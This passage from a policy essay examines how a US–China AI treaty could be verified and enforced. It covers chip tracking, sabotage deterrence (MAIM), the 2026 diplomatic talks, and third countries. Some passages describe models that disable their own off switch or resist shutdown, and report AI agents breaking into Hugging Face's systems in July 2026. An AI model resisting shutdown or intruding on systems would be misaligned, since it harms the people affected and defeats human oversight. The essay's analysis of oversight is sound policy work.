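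The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two statements may refer to different kinds of check, since a signal that catches an ordinary smuggler is much easier to build than one that a government's engineers can't fake.

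Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms, so it doesn't guarantee location signals. It describes inspections as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, which gives a smuggler time to borrow chips for the day of the inspection. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

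The act would help the United States track the chips it sells abroad, but it would do little to help verify a treaty with China. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, which China would most want to check, or the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

### What chip tracking misses

Research can weaken a limit on computing, because a better algorithm can produce a far more capable system from the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold. Their proposed treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would enforce the ban by keeping in touch with researchers, interviewing them and rewarding informants. The leading companies have around 5,000 technical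 staff, few enough to monitor this way, but a handful of people with ordinary computers can also find a better algorithm. A government would also find it much harder to prove that its scientists were not doing banned research than to show an inspector a room full of chips.

**Training spread over many sites.** Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips together have as much computing power as the hidden cluster of 1,000, but each is below the treaty's registration limit. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, and it bans research into training methods designed to avoid monitoring. An inspector would still have to discover that the 63 clusters were sharing a task. Slow connections between sites make such training inefficient today, but Harack and colleagues assume that it will become practical with little loss.

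**Models that already exist.** By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty can't undo that, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues admit that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. They accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is now out of date, given METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. A treaty signed today would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls monitoring their use difficult because inspectors would need to know about every running copy.

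Governments that track chips can learn how much computing a model took but very little about how it behaves. A state could stay within every limit in the draft treaty and still run a model that disables its own off switch. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have broken a limit on training, because the agents that carried it out were copies of models that OpenAI had already trained. Governments need trustworthy evaluations to find out whether a model resists shutdown, and those evaluations depend on the least mature of the technologies described here.

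Knowing where the chips are makes it easier to stop a model that resists. A model can't run without hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a monitored data centre as a reliable last resort. This works only if no copy is running elsewhere, so the site must also be secure enough to prevent the weights from being copied out. Inspectors could rehearse the procedure by watching an operator switch off a whole building and checking that the model had stopped everywhere. Verifying a shutdown in a real emergency would be harder, because one government would have to convince the other within hours that it had found every copy. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work.

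## What follows when a state is caught, and the prospects for a US–China agreement

If inspectors found that the United States or China was secretly training a forbidden AI model, no court could make it stop. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that accept its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so if either broke an AI agreement, the other could respond only on its own or with its allies.

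### When a threat is credible

A threat deters a state only if that state expects the other side to carry it out. Let *L* be what the enforcing state would lose if it ignored a violation, *r* the share of that loss a response would prevent, *π* the enforcing state's confidence that the violation is real, and *E* the cost of the response, including any retaliation. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

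*πrL* > *E*.

Suppose *L* is 100 and the enforcing state is 60% sure of its evidence. New export controls that prevent half the loss at a cost of 20 are worthwhile, because their expected benefit is 30. An attack that prevents 90% of the loss at a cost of 70 is not worthwhile, because its expected benefit is only 54. At 90% confidence, the attack's expected benefit rises to 81, so the threat to attack becomes believable. Good verification therefore makes the most severe threats more believable, as well as catching more cheats.

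A treaty can also make violations easier to prove. Baker and colleagues note that it could define a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. Such a refusal is much easier to prove than a secret training run.

| Response | Is the threat credible? | How quickly it works | Cost to the enforcing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in kind | Yes | Months, the time a training run takes | A more dangerous race |
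| Withdrawal | Yes | Days to suspend, often months to leave formally | Loss of inspections |
| Export controls | Yes, but the US already uses them | Months to years | Lost sales, and a stronger rival chip industry |
| Broad sanctions | Only for a short time | Weeks to years | Very high between large trading partners |
| Denial of shared benefits | Yes, if the enforcer can cut them off | Hours for cloud services, years for chips | Low |
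| Covert sabotage | Partly | Days, after long preparation | Retaliation in kind |
| Armed attack | Barely, against a nuclear power | Hours | Possibly war |

### Responses short of force

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party seriously breaches it. A threat to resume training in response is credible because the injured state often wants to do so anyway. But it would need months to train a new model, and the cheat would keep its head start in the meantime. If the two states had stopped training because they feared losing control of the result, a second forbidden model would also add to the danger.

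Withdrawing from a treaty in response to cheating could take too long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the INF Treaty required six, and a lead in AI could last no longer than that. A right to suspend the limits immediately would work better. Whether it withdrew or suspended the limits, the injured state would probably lose its inspectors' access when it most wanted to know what its rival was doing.

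The United States' hold on advanced chips gives it a special advantage in export controls, but it restricts China's access whether or not China behaves well, so the existing controls can't deter a new offence. To regain that leverage, Washington would have to relax some controls in return for compliance and threaten to restore them. Baker and colleagues suggest how this might work. If states could verify what exported chips were doing, the United States could replace bans on whole countries with rules on how the chips are used, and its companies could sell more.

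That offer may now appeal less to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few while China tried to build its own industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind. China is presumably turning down chips it needs because it expects the supply to stop again.

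Broad sanctions would hurt both countries. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and about five weeks later they agreed to cut them sharply. China can also restrict exports of rare earths, metals that makers of electronics and weapons need. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025, then suspended most of the controls weeks later as part of a trade truce. Each side can evidently hurt the other within weeks, but neither seems willing to endure the damage to itself for long. Sanctions are therefore more useful for forcing a negotiation than for stopping a training run.

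Denying shared benefits is less burdensome to impose, but the United States and China would first have to create those benefits. An agreement could give members access to powerful models through a jointly supervised cloud service, or to chips whose licences must be renewed regularly. The other members could then cut off a violator within hours.

The quickest tool would be a chip that others could disable remotely. Because this power could be abused, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve its use. If there were only two parties, the suspect could block its own punishment, so a workable rule would need a group of states in which no single member had a veto.

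### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects this has less reason to try.

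The measures a rival threatens escalate from spying to secretly degrading training runs, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the site. According to the proposal, this already roughly describes relations between the great powers, because any government would act to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage or losing control of a superintelligent system. The proposal's main attraction is that it needs no treaty or court.

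Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' progress to carry out the threat in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no outward sign. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence doesn't require perfect information and that spies can learn a lot about projects that need large data centres and many staff.

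The events of July 2026 somewhat support the critics. OpenAI's own employees, who had far better access than any spy, did not notice the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have more time to notice a project that lasted months, but its government's attempt to sabotage the project could still fail. If a rival has a 60% chance of noticing a project in time and its sabotage works half the time, 70% of projects still succeed. The rival may also attack a harmless project by mistake.

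Another dispute is over the red line, the point at which states would begin sabotage. The main proposed line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that this line is less clear than in nuclear deterrence, where a missile strike is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked with blurred lines, and that governments can clarify this one by talking to each other.

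Automation of AI research has come gradually, and no government is known to have treated the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as crossing a red line. David Abecassis of MIRI proposes an earlier red line in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because it may be too late to act once recursion starts. This would give rivals more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research, and a threat to bomb ordinary research is hard to believe.

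The most serious objection to MAIM is the danger of escalation. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it threatens states that have not attacked anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, warn in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such thinking could encourage states to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on the sequence of measures in advance, build data centres away from cities and start with sabotage that kills nobody. These steps would help, but a government whose power grid fails during a crisis may not wait to find out whether the cause was a limited cyberattack on a data centre or the start of a war.

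Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. An AI project can recover even faster if it has copied its model's weights to another site. A clumsy attack could also disable the systems that monitor a dangerous model while leaving the model running.

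MAIM mostly restrains whichever country is ahead, currently the United States, so Washington would be accepting a doctrine under which China might sabotage American data centres. The fear of sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement, but it may make both governments more cautious, and it gives them a reason to prefer inspections.

### The talks of 2026

The US and China held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

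Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts at Fudan University in Shanghai said that trade negotiators now handled most AI business between the two countries. They welcomed this as a relatively frequent and stable channel, and expected the talks to centre on export controls and model governance. The arrangement keeps the two sides talking, but it also gives each side a reason to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

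Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first exchange during trade talks in New York around 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

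Trump's public position was different. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

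The governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text refers to it as AI throughout. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

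Nobody has publicly explained the channel's purpose in detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

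On 10 November Bessent gave a speech at a dinner in New York about the coming talks in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme and keep their differences under control.

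### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

Six days later, as Trump set out for China, his administration tightened its chip restrictions. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026) describes a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must also apply for US licences to receive advanced chips, because Washington thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to China. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

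The rule also shows how slowly export controls can work. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era licensing rule, but it did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, Reuters reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, though the Commerce Department issued it. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

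Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and again said AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that he also said, without giving details, that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

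The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said the agreement covered "major" military actions, which is a much narrower promise. No published text shows which is right. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement, and Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks contained one. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

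| Result of the 2026 talks | Where it appears | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts | Refusing to meet |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts | Unclear, since nobody has defined an incident |
| Military crisis memorandum | China's September text, as a plan | Nothing until the militaries sign it |
| AI under human control | Xi's remarks | Unclear, since "control" has no agreed test |
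| People involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview | Unclear, since his two versions differ |
| Limit on training or using models | Nowhere | Not applicable |

### What a statement or a hotline can do

A shared statement can make later talks easier, and officials who want restraint can quote it to their own governments. "Human control" could be read as a rule against shutdown evasion, but to enforce it, the two sides would have to define control, choose a test and let someone in to run it.

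A channel for reporting incidents can do more without enforcement, because both sides gain from avoiding an accidental war. If American AI agents broke into Chinese servers as they did into Hugging Face's, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt message could help. But the sender has to know what happened. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the July break-in until about a week after it ended, so Washington would have had nothing to report in the critical days. The receiver also has to believe the message, and a state could falsely blame its AI for an attack it had ordered.

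Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union developed one partly by agreeing on routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests. A similar agreement on AI could require a message within 24 hours whenever an AI agent entered a computer system in the other country without permission, however minor the damage.

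Neither arrangement limits what a state may build. A verifiable limit needs a numerical threshold or a test, a way to check compliance, and a response to violations. The published results of 2026 contain none of these.

### Why each side might sign or refuse

The gap in computing power shapes what each government would accept. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took a month in Tennessee would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and a Chinese developer can combine several or rent chips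 abroad, which the November rule targets.

The two countries would therefore want different limits. A ceiling on the size of training runs would stop American developers first and let Chinese ones catch up, while a freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, Horinger will be able to do in about 18 months what only the Tennessee site can do now. The United States has more to offer today than it will have then, but a government that believes it is winning seldom hurries to make a deal for that reason.

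The two countries would also need different things from inspections. If operators can hide 1% of a site's chip time, they can hide 14 times as much computing at a site 14 times as large. So China would need stricter accounting at American sites than the United States would need at Chinese ones, while the United States would worry more about smuggled and undeclared chips.

American leaders have mostly spoken as if the race were worth winning. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers use. Both men still have reasons to want a limit, because an escaped Chinese model could damage American systems, and restrictions on American developers would be easier to defend if Chinese developers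 faced them too.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation, though Roytburg notes that this lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power. One of Xi's main requests in September was looser chip controls. Asia Times (2026) reports that commentators in China think Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further restrictions would only speed up China's self-sufficiency. The Fudan experts are more hopeful, and in May Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as "promising".

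China would find limits on releasing model weights especially hard to accept. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, which attracts users abroad. Those users run the models on their own chips, which helps because China is short of chips. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off the July attack, so they used an open Chinese one. But a serious rule on shutdown would have to restrict the release of the most capable weights, because they can't be recalled. China would be giving up its main way of competing, while leading American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little.

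Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly as a competitive tool that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The most likely progress is a clearer channel for reporting incidents, with named contacts and a definition of what to report, because neither side would have to give up any capability. A verified limit looks unlikely without a much larger shock. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. Governments that had already tested inspection methods would be able to use such a moment, while others might lose time debating how to count chips.

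### Third countries and the United Nations

The lower the limit, the more countries would have to join. Few states could secretly assemble enough chips to break a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but almost any country could hide the container of chips needed to break one of 10<sup>24</sup>. Tracking new chips would also require the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to take part, because much of the supply chain is there. States that host large data centres for foreign customers, such as Malaysia, would have to admit inspectors.

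Taiwan would be the hardest member to include, because China claims the island and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. Nuclear safeguards provide a possible model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States.

If Washington and Beijing agreed, they could impose many rules on other countries. The November chip rule already requires companies in five countries to ask for American permission, although none of those countries negotiated it. If the two powers controlled most of the world's advanced chips, they could sell them only to buyers who accepted inspections. They could also go to the Security Council, which can bind all UN members if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes. The Council did this in 2004, when it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction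 from terrorists.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that other countries would want something in return for accepting limits. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their weapons. Other states obtained a promise of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. India still refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built a bomb. An AI treaty that let two countries keep the most powerful models and capped everyone else's would face the same complaint.

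Some governments already object that safety rules could be used to deny them technology. At the Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, Pakistan's foreign minister supported human control but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China presents the organization as a way to share AI with the developing world, so China would find it hard to join the United States in rationing the technology.

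Amodei suggested to the Council that governments begin with promises any country could make, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. That order would give smaller countries a part in writing the rules before anyone asked them to accept limits. It would also take time, and the United States and China have instead started with an alert system that covers only the two of them.
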